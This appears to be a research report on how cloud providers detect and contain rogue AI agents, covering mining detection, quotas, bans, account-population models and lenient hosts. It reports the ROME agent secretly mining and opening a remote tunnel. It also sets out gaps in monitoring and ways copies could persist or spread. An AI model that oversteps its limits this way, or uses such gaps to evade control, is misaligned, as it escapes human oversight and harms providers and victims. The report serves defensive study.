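Amazon also runs its own automated security monitoring, and other large providers presumably do too, but they publish much less about it. The product documentation is therefore good evidence of what providers can detect, but weaker evidence of what they check on every account.

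### How providers detect cryptocurrency mining

Miners repeat a calculation an enormous number of times for a chance to earn new coins. Most join a pool, a service that divides the work among many computers and shares the proceeds.

Cryptocurrency mining gets so much attention because it is expensive for the victim. Peacock, a product manager at Google Cloud, wrote in 2023 that a single attack can run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing charges within days. A 2022 Google report found mining in 65% of compromised cloud accounts.

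A mining program has to keep contacting its pool, so the simplest test is to check a server's traffic against a list of known mining addresses. Google and Amazon both raise an alert when a server contacts or looks up a listed address. AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* rates contact with a mining address as high severity and its spam alert as medium. The provider can run this test without looking inside the machine, but it must already know the address.

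Google also searches the machine's memory. Its scanner runs in the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. From there it can read a customer's memory from outside, which Google Cloud says makes it resistant to the countermeasures of sophisticated malware. The scanner looks for two kinds of signature:

- **Hashes**, which are short fingerprints of blocks of memory. The scanner compares them with the fingerprints of known mining programs.
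- **Patterns**, such as constant numbers that appear in the mining calculation. These may also reveal a program whose exact fingerprint isn't on Google's list.

The scanner also uses the names of running programs, how much processor time each one uses, and readings from counters built into the processor. It checks each machine immediately after the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. A mining program that started just after a scan could therefore run for nearly half an hour before the next one.

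Steady full load is a weaker clue because honest AI customers also run their GPUs at full capacity, so a provider that flagged it would flag some of its best customers. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded 20 hardware readings from an Nvidia L40S GPU under different workloads. Training quickly raised the GPU's power draw to 349 watts, and its temperature levelled off at 66°C after about two minutes.

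In the same experiment, a simulated mining program could be recognised because the chip's clock stayed at a fixed speed while the usual software reading showed the processor as less busy than that speed would suggest. This mismatch is a more specific clue than high load, but the evidence comes from one type of GPU and a simulation of mining.

Neither Google nor Amazon appears to publish how often its detector catches mining or raises a false alarm. Amazon advises customers with a legitimate blockchain business to suppress one of its mining alerts, so false alarms happen.

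### Google's offer to pay for undetected mining

Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, customers can claim up to $1 million in credits in any 12 months for the computing costs of mining attacks that Google fails to warn them about. Google presumably wouldn't offer this if it expected its detector to miss many large attacks.

The conditions make the offer a poor guide to the detection rate. The customer must have one of the two higher tiers of Google's security package, follow its recommended practices, and file a claim within 30 days of the start of the attack. The offer excludes Windows machines, machines with encrypted memory, and several Google Cloud services.

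Warning a customer that an account's credentials have leaked also counts as notice, so it meets Google's obligation under the programme even if Google never detects the mining that follows.

The programme covers only mining by intruders. Customers who mine on their own accounts break Google's terms of service, so Google has reason to look for them too, but it makes no similar promise about detecting them.

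### Amazon's mining campaign of November 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a series of attacks that began on November 2, 2025. The intruders used stolen credentials that gave them nearly full control over customers' accounts. Their mining programs were running within 10 minutes of the first access.

They tried to get as much computing power as each account allowed. Amazon's example includes 14 groups of servers, each set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999. Together, the groups would start with 280 machines if the account's quota permitted it.

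GuardDuty detected someone using the credentials from an unusual network and location and issuing commands that were unusual for those accounts. It also detected the servers contacting known mining addresses. Amazon's engineers identified the wider campaign when they found similar techniques in several customers' accounts.

AWS says that it alerted customers quickly but doesn't give a time. The 10 minutes is how long the attackers took to start mining. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Amazon first detected the activity on November 2, the date Amazon gives for the start of the campaign. That would mean Amazon detected the campaign on the day it began, unless Amazon dates the start from its first alert.

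There is some reason to suspect that it does. The attackers had uploaded their mining package to a public library on October 29, four days earlier, and it eventually had over 100,000 downloads. One victim can account for many of these, because each new server may fetch its own copy, but the number suggests that a lot of mining started before anyone stopped it.

Part of this detection would also work against a rogue agent in a stolen account, because the location and commands would have been just as unusual if the intruder had installed a language model instead of a mining program.

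### The ROME case

At least one AI agent has set off an alarm for cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team linked to Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a model for programming and other multi-step work. The model practised by running commands on Alibaba Cloud servers and received rewards for successful attempts.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from a team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder.

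But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining and opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address, though none of its prompts had asked for either.

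The first warning came from network monitoring, not from the team's training statistics, even though the mining was taking GPU time away from training. This suggests that the destination of traffic is a better clue than GPU load. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how many GPUs the agent used, how long it mined or what it earned, so we can't tell how quickly the firewall caught it.

The team could identify the agent as the culprit only because it had the agent's logs. A provider wouldn't have a rogue agent's logs and would probably assume the customer was a human miner, but it could still enforce a ban on mining.

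ROME was also an easier case than a rogue agent would be, because it ran on servers belonging to somebody else's project, behind a managed firewall, and the people in charge investigated the alerts.

### An agent that only runs its own model

Mining cryptocurrency on a rented server usually earns less than the rent, so it makes sense mainly when somebody else is paying. A rogue agent with a stolen account might try it, but it would then face providers' best-developed detectors.

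None of the mining tests would flag an agent that only ran its own model. Its server wouldn't contact a mining pool, and its memory would contain the same kinds of model files and software as many other customers' machines. Its GPUs would be busy whenever the model was generating text, as would those of a company running a chatbot.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to detect AI systems outside human control and interviewed 14 experts. They concluded that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. One software engineer thought it would be futile to try to tell agents from people by technical traces, and recommended treating an agent like any other suspicious user.

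The experts also disagreed that a provider could simply flag whatever looks odd. An AI security engineer described years of attempts to detect unusual server or browser behaviour automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that." Signatures that people had written for known threats had worked better.

Amazon's account of the 2025 campaign is more positive about anomaly detection, but Amazon was describing its own product and a case in which it had worked. The attackers also contacted known mining addresses, so Amazon didn't have to rely on anomalies alone. The interviews are limited too, since only four dealt with infrastructure and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of a rogue agent to test their ideas against.

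If signatures work best, the first copy of a rogue agent would be the hardest to catch. Once someone had found a copy and examined its software, providers could search for the same software elsewhere, much as Google searches for cryptocurrency mining programs. This could work against a growing population of copies as long as their software stayed similar.

An agent that called a model over the internet would leave a different trace, because its server would keep connecting to one of the few companies that run frontier models. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called monitoring this traffic the most reliable detection strategy available.

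A cloud provider seems unlikely to recognise a rogue agent by monitoring its calls to AI models. Many ordinary programs now make such calls, so only an unusual volume or timing would stand out, as Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens a day at a cost of about $75, which is a normal bill for a small software company. The AI company is in a better position to recognise the agent because it receives the agent's actual requests.

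### Signals that an agent might still give off

Sending a terabyte of model weights at one gigabit per second takes over two hours. AWS has a medium-severity alert for unusual traffic volume, and Google Cloud advises customers to watch for mass downloads from storage and other unusual data movement.

A customer who transfers a terabyte of data into a GPU rental firm's servers gives the firm little reason for suspicion. Transferring a terabyte out is more suspicious, because a customer who serves a model mostly sends out short answers. Providers already meter outgoing data, and some charge for it, so they have the records to spot such transfers. But customers also move models between providers and make backups, so checking for large outgoing transfers would still produce false alarms.

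GPU sensors wouldn't add much. In the L40S experiment, a program that imitated data theft used less power than an idle GPU, and detecting it required combining the low power reading with higher outgoing traffic from the card. That traffic averaged 603 kilobytes per second, so copying a terabyte would take about 19 days. A faster copy would presumably show up first in the network records.

A new account that rents GPUs on its first day could justify a closer look at a large cloud provider, where most customers don't need one that soon, especially if the account had a poor fraud score at sign-up. At a GPU rental firm, nearly every new customer rents one immediately. A new account also has no history, so the provider can compare it only with other new customers.

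AWS has separate alerts for outgoing spam, several kinds of outgoing denial-of-service attack (flooding a target with traffic until it stops working), and contact with servers that control malware. Bollinger and colleagues expect a spreading agent to leave network traces that resemble those of a swarm of bots. The ROME agent's attempts to reach an internal network triggered the firewall.

These alerts target what an agent does to other people, so they would catch it only if it did something conspicuous. An agent that earned money from the business email scams in METR's scenario might need to send each victim only a few carefully written messages, which wouldn't look like bulk spam. An agent that did lawful freelance work might never trigger an attack alert.

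A change in how a stolen account is used could be a sign of a rogue agent. If an online shop that had only rented small web servers suddenly started running a language model on eight GPUs, both the provider and the shop's owner would have reason to ask why. An account that the agent opened itself would run a model from the first day, so there would be no such change to notice.

### Research on classifying AI workloads

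Several research groups have tried to work out what a GPU is doing from its physical readings. Most want to help regulators detect the training of large models, so they concentrate on telling training apart from inference (running a finished model). A rogue agent would mainly do inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine basic readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once per second. The data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference, and other work such as video processing and mining, on nine types of Nvidia GPU.

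The classifier was 98.2% accurate at deciding whether a GPU was training a model. It recognised 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training. It needed only seconds of data and no access to the customer's code or model. But it put inference in the same category as mining and video processing, so a provider would learn little about a rogue agent even from a correct result.

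*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. It used five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200 GPU's power draw, measured 10 million times per second. The method requires a physical probe around the GPU's power cables, so a provider couldn't introduce it with a software update.

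Even a perfect version of this classifier would barely narrow the search. If a GPU rental firm has 10,000 customers and half of them, including one rogue agent, run AI models, the classifier would still leave 5,000 suspects.

Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers what they plan to run and checking their answers against usage data. This could expose a customer who claimed to be rendering films while running a language model, but not a rogue agent that truthfully said it was running an AI model.

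A provider would need to know what the model was being used for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed a version of this problem as unsolved, namely whether providers could tell from the data they already collect that an inference workload involved malicious cyberactivity. The two 2026 classifiers identify the type of computation and were not built to identify its purpose.

### Limits from privacy, encryption and false positives

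A provider could learn an agent's purpose by reading its files and its model's output. Heim and colleagues explain that providers look at customers' data only with permission, when they must to keep the service running, or when the law compels them. Companies put trade secrets and medical records on rented machines because they trust providers to respect these limits, so a provider that started reading everything could lose far more business than a few rogue agents would cost it.

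Google's memory scanner is an example of limited monitoring. It reads memory automatically, and Google says that it analyses only what it needs to detect threats. In principle, a similar scanner could look for the files of popular open models, because customers who download the same version get identical files. But it would flag everyone who used those models, and customers who accept a search for malware might not want their provider to keep a list of the AI models they run.

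Some cloud machines encrypt their memory to keep sensitive data private even from the provider, so Google's scanner can't read it. The provider still has its billing records and can see how much data the machine sends and where. Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware will eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest, but the customer would have to cooperate.

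Sharing a GPU among several customers also makes monitoring harder. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that virtualisation hides low-level readings, which makes it harder to attribute computing power to a customer or to detect that someone has secretly repurposed a machine. Classifiers may therefore do worse in a data centre with shared GPUs than in an experiment that uses a whole GPU.

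Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier workload classifiers, one of which reached 95% accuracy, and pointed out that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Real customers use a much wider mix of software. They also thought that a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

The newer classifier's 3.06% false positive rate is lower, but it applies to short stretches of data, mostly 30 seconds long. If the errors were spread evenly, a server that never trained a model would get about 88 false flags a day from 2,880 30-second stretches. A provider could reduce that by combining many results before deciding, although this would help less if the errors were concentrated among a few customers with unusual workloads.

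Rahman and Tajdari expect commercial providers to set a stricter threshold than regulators would, so that they flag fewer legitimate customers, even though they would also miss more real targets. A provider can be fairly strict about cryptocurrency mining because a match with a known program or address is strong evidence by itself. The provider has no comparable evidence against a rogue agent that pays its bills and runs an ordinary model, so any threshold loose enough to catch the agent would probably also flag a large share of the provider's AI customers.

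## How far do quotas, rate limits and bans hold an agent back?

Quotas and spending caps apply to every new account, so a provider doesn't have to recognise a rogue agent to limit it. A new AWS customer starts with no GPUs and has to request them, while some specialised GPU firms give new customers enough GPUs to run a very large model. Bans usually follow hours or days after a complaint. A population of agents could outgrow the bans only if each account led to more than one other before it closed.

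### Starting quotas and spending caps

AWS counts its quotas in virtual processors, which are shares of a physical chip. According to the version of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* written for its separate European cloud, a new account can run ordinary machines totaling five virtual processors in each region, and no GPU machines. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists the same defaults for spot machines, which are cheaper because AWS can take them back at short notice.

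Five virtual processors are plenty for an agent that calls a model over the internet, so the GPU quota only restricts agents that run their own model weights.

Free trials have stricter limits. Google Cloud gives new customers $300 in credit to spend over 90 days, but they can't add GPUs or request a higher quota until they upgrade to a paid account. When the credit or the time runs out, Google stops everything the customer has created. AWS (2025) offers up to $200 in credits on a free plan that lasts six months. The plan excludes services that could quickly use up the credits, and AWS closes the account when the plan expires.

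GPU firms set looser limits because nearly all their customers need GPUs right away. Runpod, a GPU rental firm, lets a new account spend up to $80 an hour, enough for 26 GPUs if each costs $3 an hour. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for customers, allows an account no training GPUs until it has a payment method, then up to 32 of each of three advanced types. The customer still has to buy credits in advance, and the allowance covers only training jobs, so an agent couldn't simply run itself on those GPUs.

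Rate limits matter less to a single agent. Many websites limit how many accounts can come from one network address, which hinders someone who wants thousands of accounts but not someone who wants one. AI companies also limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Bollinger and colleagues imagined a very active agent using 5 million tokens a day, which averages about 3,500 a minute. A limit low enough to slow that agent would also slow many small businesses.

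### How many GPUs a model needs

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The size of the weights is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one.

A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 54 GB of memory. It fits on one 80 GB GPU, which Google Cloud rents out, and leaves 26 GB for the text the model is working on. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 GB, so it takes at least 13 of these GPUs just to hold the model. Since providers often rent large GPUs in servers of eight, the customer would probably need two whole servers.

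Newer GPUs hold more. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB, so eight of them could hold the trillion-parameter model with 128 GB to spare.

A quota of one GPU would therefore stop the larger model but not the smaller one. The smaller one could still be dangerous. In Palisade's experiment, a Qwen model that fits on one high-end GPU copied itself to a vulnerable machine in 33% of attempts. But the most capable open models have close to a trillion parameters, so a low quota would at least force an agent to run on a weaker model.

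Runpod's cap of $80 an hour would allow either. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 13 GPUs needed for the large model would cost $39 an hour, so the agent could run two copies for $78.

### Getting a quota raised

AWS raises quotas automatically as a customer uses the service, and customers can also request an increase. They must make a separate request for each region, and AWS advises them to describe what they plan to do. To run one of AWS's large GPU machines, the p6-b200.48xlarge, an agent would have to raise its quota from zero to 192 virtual processors. AWS would probably examine a request of that size from a new account more closely than a request for one small GPU.

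TU Delft, a Dutch university, tells its researchers in a guide that AWS usually handles these changes in less than one working day. AWS presumably trusts a university's accounts more than a stranger's. Support staff at Vultr, a smaller cloud company, review every request by hand and look for steady use and a good payment history.

Google Cloud customers have complained on its forum about how hard it is to get even one GPU:

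- In *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026), a customer who had upgraded from the free trial still had a quota of zero in every region more than two days later.
- The author of *Unable to increase GPU quota* wanted one GPU to train a Korean speech model, and the form would accept no number above zero.
- A customer called miend, in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, describes automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales team said it couldn't help because the project was personal and didn't belong to an organisation.

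These complaints show that Google sometimes refuses requests that come with a sensible written explanation, but not how often, since people rarely post about requests that went through. An AI agent would find writing a convincing explanation the easiest part of the process. It would find a payment history much harder to produce, since that takes both money and weeks of ordinary use.

An agent in a stolen account could skip the wait, because an established customer may already have a large GPU quota.

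Even a granted quota doesn't guarantee a machine. Google Cloud warns that a region can run out of machines, and the customer then has to try elsewhere or wait. GPU shortages therefore hold back rogue agents as well as other customers.

### PURPLEURCHIN and the end of easy free accounts

Human criminals made the best-documented attempt to get around quotas by opening many accounts. In October 2022, the cloud security company Sysdig described a cryptocurrency mining campaign it named PURPLEURCHIN. The miners opened free accounts automatically, used up each one's free computing time, and moved on to the next. In *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, Morin (2022) counted more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on the app-hosting service Heroku, and 900 on the similar service Buddy.

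In *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (January 2023), Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported finding over 130,000 accounts opened by a group of cryptocurrency miners, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019. At the peak, the miners' software opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute, so GitHub's CAPTCHA and sign-up limits were doing little to stop it.

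The Hacker News (2023) reports that the campaign opened three GitHub accounts in September 2022, 1,652 in October and 20,725 in November. The campaign's busiest month came after Sysdig published its findings about it on October 25. At its peak rate, the software could have opened all of November's accounts in three to five days.

The miners earned very little. Morin estimated that they would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, while using about $103,000 of GitHub's resources. Morin put GitHub's cost at $15 a month per account, so $103,000 corresponds to roughly 6,900 accounts used for a month, each earning about two cents.

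Even a cheap obstacle can make a business like that unprofitable. One text-message verification, at the 2025 average US price of $0.26, would have cost about 13 times what one of these accounts earned.

The miners also opened some paid accounts, using fake or possibly stolen cards, and left the bills unpaid. One of the largest debts Unit 42 found was only $190, although it suspected there were bigger ones.

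Providers had started to tighten their free plans before Sysdig's report, because other miners were also abusing them. From May 2021, GitLab (2021), a rival of GitHub, required new users to provide a valid payment card before using free computing time. Two months later it capped the free minutes for public projects in new groups and accounts. Heroku stopped offering free plans from November 28, 2022, because its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse.

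The free accounts would have been of limited use to a rogue agent even before these changes. A free GitHub machine had two processor cores and 8 GB of memory, while the 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 GB. Split across seven free machines on the open internet, the model would run very slowly, if the provider allowed it at all. Mining avoids this problem because it splits easily into thousands of small jobs that hardly need to communicate. Free accounts would suit an agent that called a model elsewhere, but 2,000 free minutes a month is only about 33 hours.

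PURPLEURCHIN is good evidence that automated sign-up could defeat the weakest checks of 2022 on a huge scale. But people built and ran the operation, and they didn't need to get a GPU.

### From a complaint to a ban

An agent that only runs its own model would rarely trigger an automatic alert, so a ban would probably have to start with a complaint from someone outside the provider.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to publish figures on how they handle complaints about illegal content and activity. One of the most detailed reports is the *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) from Worldstream, a Dutch company that rents out whole servers and doesn't manage what customers run on them.

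The provider's staff log each complaint, check that the server belongs to the provider, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. If it is, they may give the customer a deadline to fix the problem. They cut off the service if the customer doesn't act, or immediately in urgent cases.

The deadline is sensible for honest customers whose servers have been hacked, but it would also give a rogue agent warning and time to copy its weights elsewhere.

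Worldstream took a median of 48 hours to act on a complaint in 2025. The median was 24 hours for trusted flaggers, organisations whose complaints get priority under the law, but they sent only seven complaints. The hosting company Dataweb Global reports shorter medians in its *DSA Transparency Report 2024*, with six hours for complaints about scams and fraud and 12 hours for those about intellectual property.

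These times run from when a complaint arrives to when some action is taken, which may be milder than closing an account. They leave out the delay before the complaint, and the victim of a scam might need days to realise what has happened and find out which company hosts the server.

Many abuse complaints lead to no action. Worldstream acted on 23.2% of the 1,525 complaints it received about network abuse, such as attacks and malware, and on 33.4% of those about spam. Across all categories, about a third of the complaints it didn't act on were about servers that weren't Worldstream's, and nearly half lacked enough information or evidence. A well-documented complaint to the right company is therefore much more likely than average to lead to action.

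Customers faced little risk of enforcement unless someone complained about them. Worldstream doesn't routinely monitor what customers do, and in 2025 it took no action against abuse on its own initiative. Akamai, a much larger company that hosts and delivers websites, also moderates content only in response to complaints.

The number of complaints helps explain the delays. OVHcloud, Europe's largest hosting company, received about 3.3 million reports between February 17 and December 31, 2024, according to *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*, Kieran Maynard's transcription of the company's published figures. That is over 10,000 a day, and only 28% of them fell within the scope of the law.

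After closing an account, a provider can look for others that belong to the same customer. GitLab planned a tool for this in September 2021. It would store a few details about each payment card, without the full number, so that staff could see when somebody had used one card for many accounts. A provider with such a tool could find and close accounts that nobody had complained about.

The customer can then appeal. A language model could write a good appeal, but an agent whose only server has been shut down isn't running, so it can't write one. Only another copy could appeal for it, and the appeal might draw attention to that copy.

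Providers also cut off customers for billing reasons, without investigating them. Runpod stops a customer's machines when the prepaid balance reaches zero. An older Fireworks AI page describes an anti-fraud monthly spending limit that suspended the account as soon as the customer reached it.

### When a population of agents would grow

A ban stops one account. To stop a population of agents, providers have to close accounts faster than the agents open new ones.

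Suppose each live account leads to *b* new accounts a day and lasts *L* days on average. Each account then leads to an average of *b* × *L* others over its life. The number of live accounts grows if *b* × *L* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for a disease, which spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

If accounts close at a steady rate, a population that starts with *N* accounts will have about *N* × e^((*b* − 1/*L*) × *t*) after *t* days. The table starts with 100 accounts.

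| New accounts per live account | Average life | *b* × *L* | Accounts after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 5 days | 3 days | 0.6 | About 2 |
| One every 5 days | 5 days | 1 | About 100 |
| One every 5 days | 10 days | 2 | About 2,000 |
| One every 10 days | 10 days | 1 | About 100 |

If each agent gets one new account every five days, the population shrinks rapidly when agents last three days on average and doubles about once a week when they last ten. A provider could prevent growth without catching every agent quickly, as long as the average stayed under five days.

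The last row shows the effect of sign-up checks. An agent that tries to open one account a day and succeeds 20% of the time averages one new account every five days. If better screening cut its success rate to 10%, growth would stop even if each account lasted ten days. Halving the success rate lowers *b* × *L* as much as halving the life of an account, so two mediocre defenses together can work as well as one good one.

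We can use Worldstream's figures to make a rough guess at *L*. If an agent's victims start complaining after one day and every complaint works, adding Worldstream's 48 hours gives the account a three-day life and a *b* × *L* of 0.6. Now suppose victims complain once a day but only one complaint in three works. That is about the share Worldstream acted on, excluding complaints about other companies' servers and servers already offline. The first complaint that works then arrives on day three on average, so the account lasts five days, *b* × *L* rises to 1, and the population stays level. The quality of complaints could therefore matter as much as the speed of the response.

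The rate of one new account every five days is invented, and nobody has measured it for a real agent. The calculation also assumes that the agent harms people and that they complain. If nobody notices the agent, its account could last until the money runs out. An account that lasted 60 days would need to lead to only one new account every 30 days for *b* × *L* to reach 2.

GPU quotas lower *b*, because an account can't run a copy that carries its own weights until it has GPUs. If an account lasted ten days but spent the first six waiting for a quota, it would have only four days to open others, and *b* × *L* would fall from 2 to 0.8. However, an idle account gives people little reason to complain. If the ten days start only when the copy starts running, the wait slows the population's growth without reversing it.

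A small population can also die out through bad luck. In the simplest version of this model, where accounts open and close at random but steady rates, a population that starts from one account dies out with probability 1 ÷ (*b* × *L*) when *b* × *L* is above 1. If *b* × *L* is 2, the chance of dying out is 50%. A population that starts from ten unrelated accounts would die out only about 0.1% of the time. Defenses therefore help most against the first few copies.

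### Whether an account pays for itself

The agents also need money to keep growing. Before an account closes, it has to earn more than its rent plus the cost of opening it, including failed attempts.

Suppose opening an account costs $60 in total and renting one GPU costs $3 an hour, or $72 a day. With one GPU, the agent has to earn $78 a day to break even if the account lasts ten days, and $92 a day if it lasts three. Running the trillion-parameter model on 13 GPUs costs $936 a day in rent, which raises the break-even points to $942 and $956 a day.

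Rent is by far the larger cost in both cases, which limits how much quick bans would hurt profits. Bans would hurt more if the agent also lost prepaid credit. Adding $200 of lost credit to the cost of opening the one-GPU account would raise the break-even point to $98 a day if the account lasted ten days and $159 a day if it lasted three.

To open two more accounts from each one, the agent must also earn enough from it to pay for both sign-ups. No published experiment shows how much an unaided agent could earn in a day, so it isn't clear whether any of these targets is realistic.

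PURPLEURCHIN's miners avoided the problem by not paying. If a provider bills at the end of the month, an agent with a stolen card might get GPUs for free, and nearly any income would be profit. Prepayment prevents this, which may be why GPU firms that charge in advance can give new customers generous limits. AWS bills customers afterwards, and its starting quota of zero GPUs limits how large a bill a new customer can leave unpaid.

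### What the simple model leaves out

The model treats each closure as a separate event, but providers can close linked accounts together. Suppose the population would otherwise grow by about 10% a day, as it does with a ten-day life, but each day there is a 5% chance that one provider links all the accounts and closes them. The average population still grows by about 5% a day (1.105 × 0.95 = 1.05), but the chance of surviving 30 days is only about 21% (0.95³⁰). The average rises because the populations that survive become large.

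Agents could lower that risk by spreading over several companies, unless the companies shared the details of cards and devices that they had banned.

New accounts don't have to come from existing ones either. PURPLEURCHIN created its accounts from a central process, so closing a mining account did nothing to slow the creation of new ones. When accounts are created this way, the number in use settles at the number opened per day multiplied by *L*. In November 2022 PURPLEURCHIN opened an average of about 690 GitHub accounts a day, and Morin found that the miners used each GitHub project for only a day or two. That implies roughly 700 to 1,400 GitHub accounts in use at any time. Quicker bans would have reduced this number, but to bring it to zero somebody had to find and shut down the machines that were opening the accounts.

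Accounts are also an imperfect way to count agents. A Runpod account at its $80 limit could run 26 copies of the smaller model, so a population could grow for a while without opening new accounts, although a single ban would then stop all 26 copies.

Dormant copies are harder to deal with. An agent could leave its weights in storage and run nothing, which gives a provider's monitoring little to detect and outsiders no reason to complain. Storing a terabyte costs around $20 a month at a typical price of about two cents per gigabyte. Even if the number of live accounts fell to zero, dormant copies could remain and be restarted later.

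A stored copy can't start itself, though. It needs a timer or another running program to start it, and an account that still has a GPU quota and a working payment method. The longer the copy stays in storage, the more likely it is that the card will expire or its real owner will notice the charge.

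## Could the agent move to providers that check less?

An agent that the largest clouds turned away could probably rent a small server elsewhere, because some hosts accept cryptocurrency and don't ask who the customer is. It would have more trouble finding enough GPUs for a large model. Governments have acted slowly against hosts that ignore abuse complaints, and have not acted against hosts that merely don't ask for identification. An agent that hijacked machines would avoid sign-up checks.

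### What lenient providers offer and what they lack

A host that accepts cryptocurrency loses the identity check that comes with a bank card. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI systems that could pay for their own operation. The host also has less reason to screen for fraud, because customers can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment the way they can dispute a card charge.

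These hosts typically rent out small servers, which would suit an agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere. Even fairly simple software may be able to buy them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of programs that buy servers on a commercial market with Bitcoin and replicate without human help once a person starts the first one. But the researchers tested the programs on a replica of the server market before any full-scale live deployment, so the tests can't show how real hosts would react.

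Marketplaces for private GPUs have more suitable hardware, though much of it is gaming cards. A common one, Nvidia's RTX 4090, has 24 GB of memory. The 27-billion-parameter model that fits on one 80 GB data-centre GPU would need three of these cards, and a trillion-parameter model would need 42.

Splitting a model across many homes would make it very slow. If each of the 42 cards were in a different home and each hop between homes took 25 milliseconds, the model would need about a second per token. At that rate, it would produce roughly 85,000 tokens a day on a single task, compared with the 5 million that Bollinger and colleagues imagined for a very active agent. The agent could raise the total by working on several tasks at once, but each would still be slow.

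The owner of a private machine can also switch it off at any time, and may be able to read whatever is on it, including the key to the agent's wallet.

Hosts that ignore abuse complaints are called bulletproof hosts. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* describes them as selling servers that help criminals evade detection and resist police attempts to disrupt them. Criminals mostly use these servers to hide where an attack comes from, spread malware and handle stolen data, none of which requires a GPU.

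A few such hosts could still be enough to make a shrinking population of agents grow. In the earlier example, each agent opens an account every five days and providers close accounts after three days on average, so the population shrinks. If the agents instead open one account in ten at a host that ignores complaints, and accounts there last 60 days, the average account lasts 8.7 days. Each account then leads to about 1.7 others instead of 0.6, and the population grows until the agents run out of money or the lenient hosts run out of machines.

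### Conway Cloud

In February 2026, a company called Conway Research began advertising servers to AI agents. Its founder, Sigil Wen, argued in an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026) that AI systems lacked autonomy because a human still had to sign in or authorise payment before an AI system could start a server or buy a domain name.

Conway Cloud sold Linux servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, it required no account, KYC check or human registration.

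Conway Research's *Automaton* describes an agent program that the company published for free. The agent creates its own wallet and uses it to sign in. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself. Its rules forbid fraud, spam and breaking into other systems, and its creator has the right to audit every change it makes to its own code. These agents therefore aren't rogue by design, but a rogue agent could use the same servers.

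Conway Cloud didn't advertise GPU rental, so an agent that carried its own weights would have had little use for the service. Customers could use models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but Conway presumably had to buy that access from the companies that run them or from a reseller. Those companies could cut Conway off, and all its agents would lose the models at once.

It's hard to tell how large Conway Cloud became. TBPN Digest's summary mentions thousands of running agents, and AI Explorer's *Automaton* reports more than 18,000 registrations within days of the launch. Neither is a strong source, and an agent could register without renting a server. Wen said he had bought more physical servers to meet demand, but Bankless wrote that nobody had yet verified whether the service worked at a meaningful scale. One early user complained that a new server had vanished from the control panel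 and that the buttons for buying credit didn't work.

It is also unclear what Conway Cloud checks today, or whether it has kept its offer of service without registration.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized the launch, objecting to agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent pay without anyone's approval, but that administrators can still shut down the agent's server. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze the coins in a particular wallet.

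### How much agents buy with cryptocurrency

Conway's agents pay through x402, a system that lets software pay in stablecoins for each thing it requests over the web. Supporters cite x402's hundreds of millions of payments as evidence that AI agents already have their own economy.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that about 54% of this activity by value was fictitious, meaning that the money went back to the payer or circulated within a closed group. They examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base, the blockchain that Conway uses, over the 280 days up to June 23, 2026. At most $20.3 million could have been genuine trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name.

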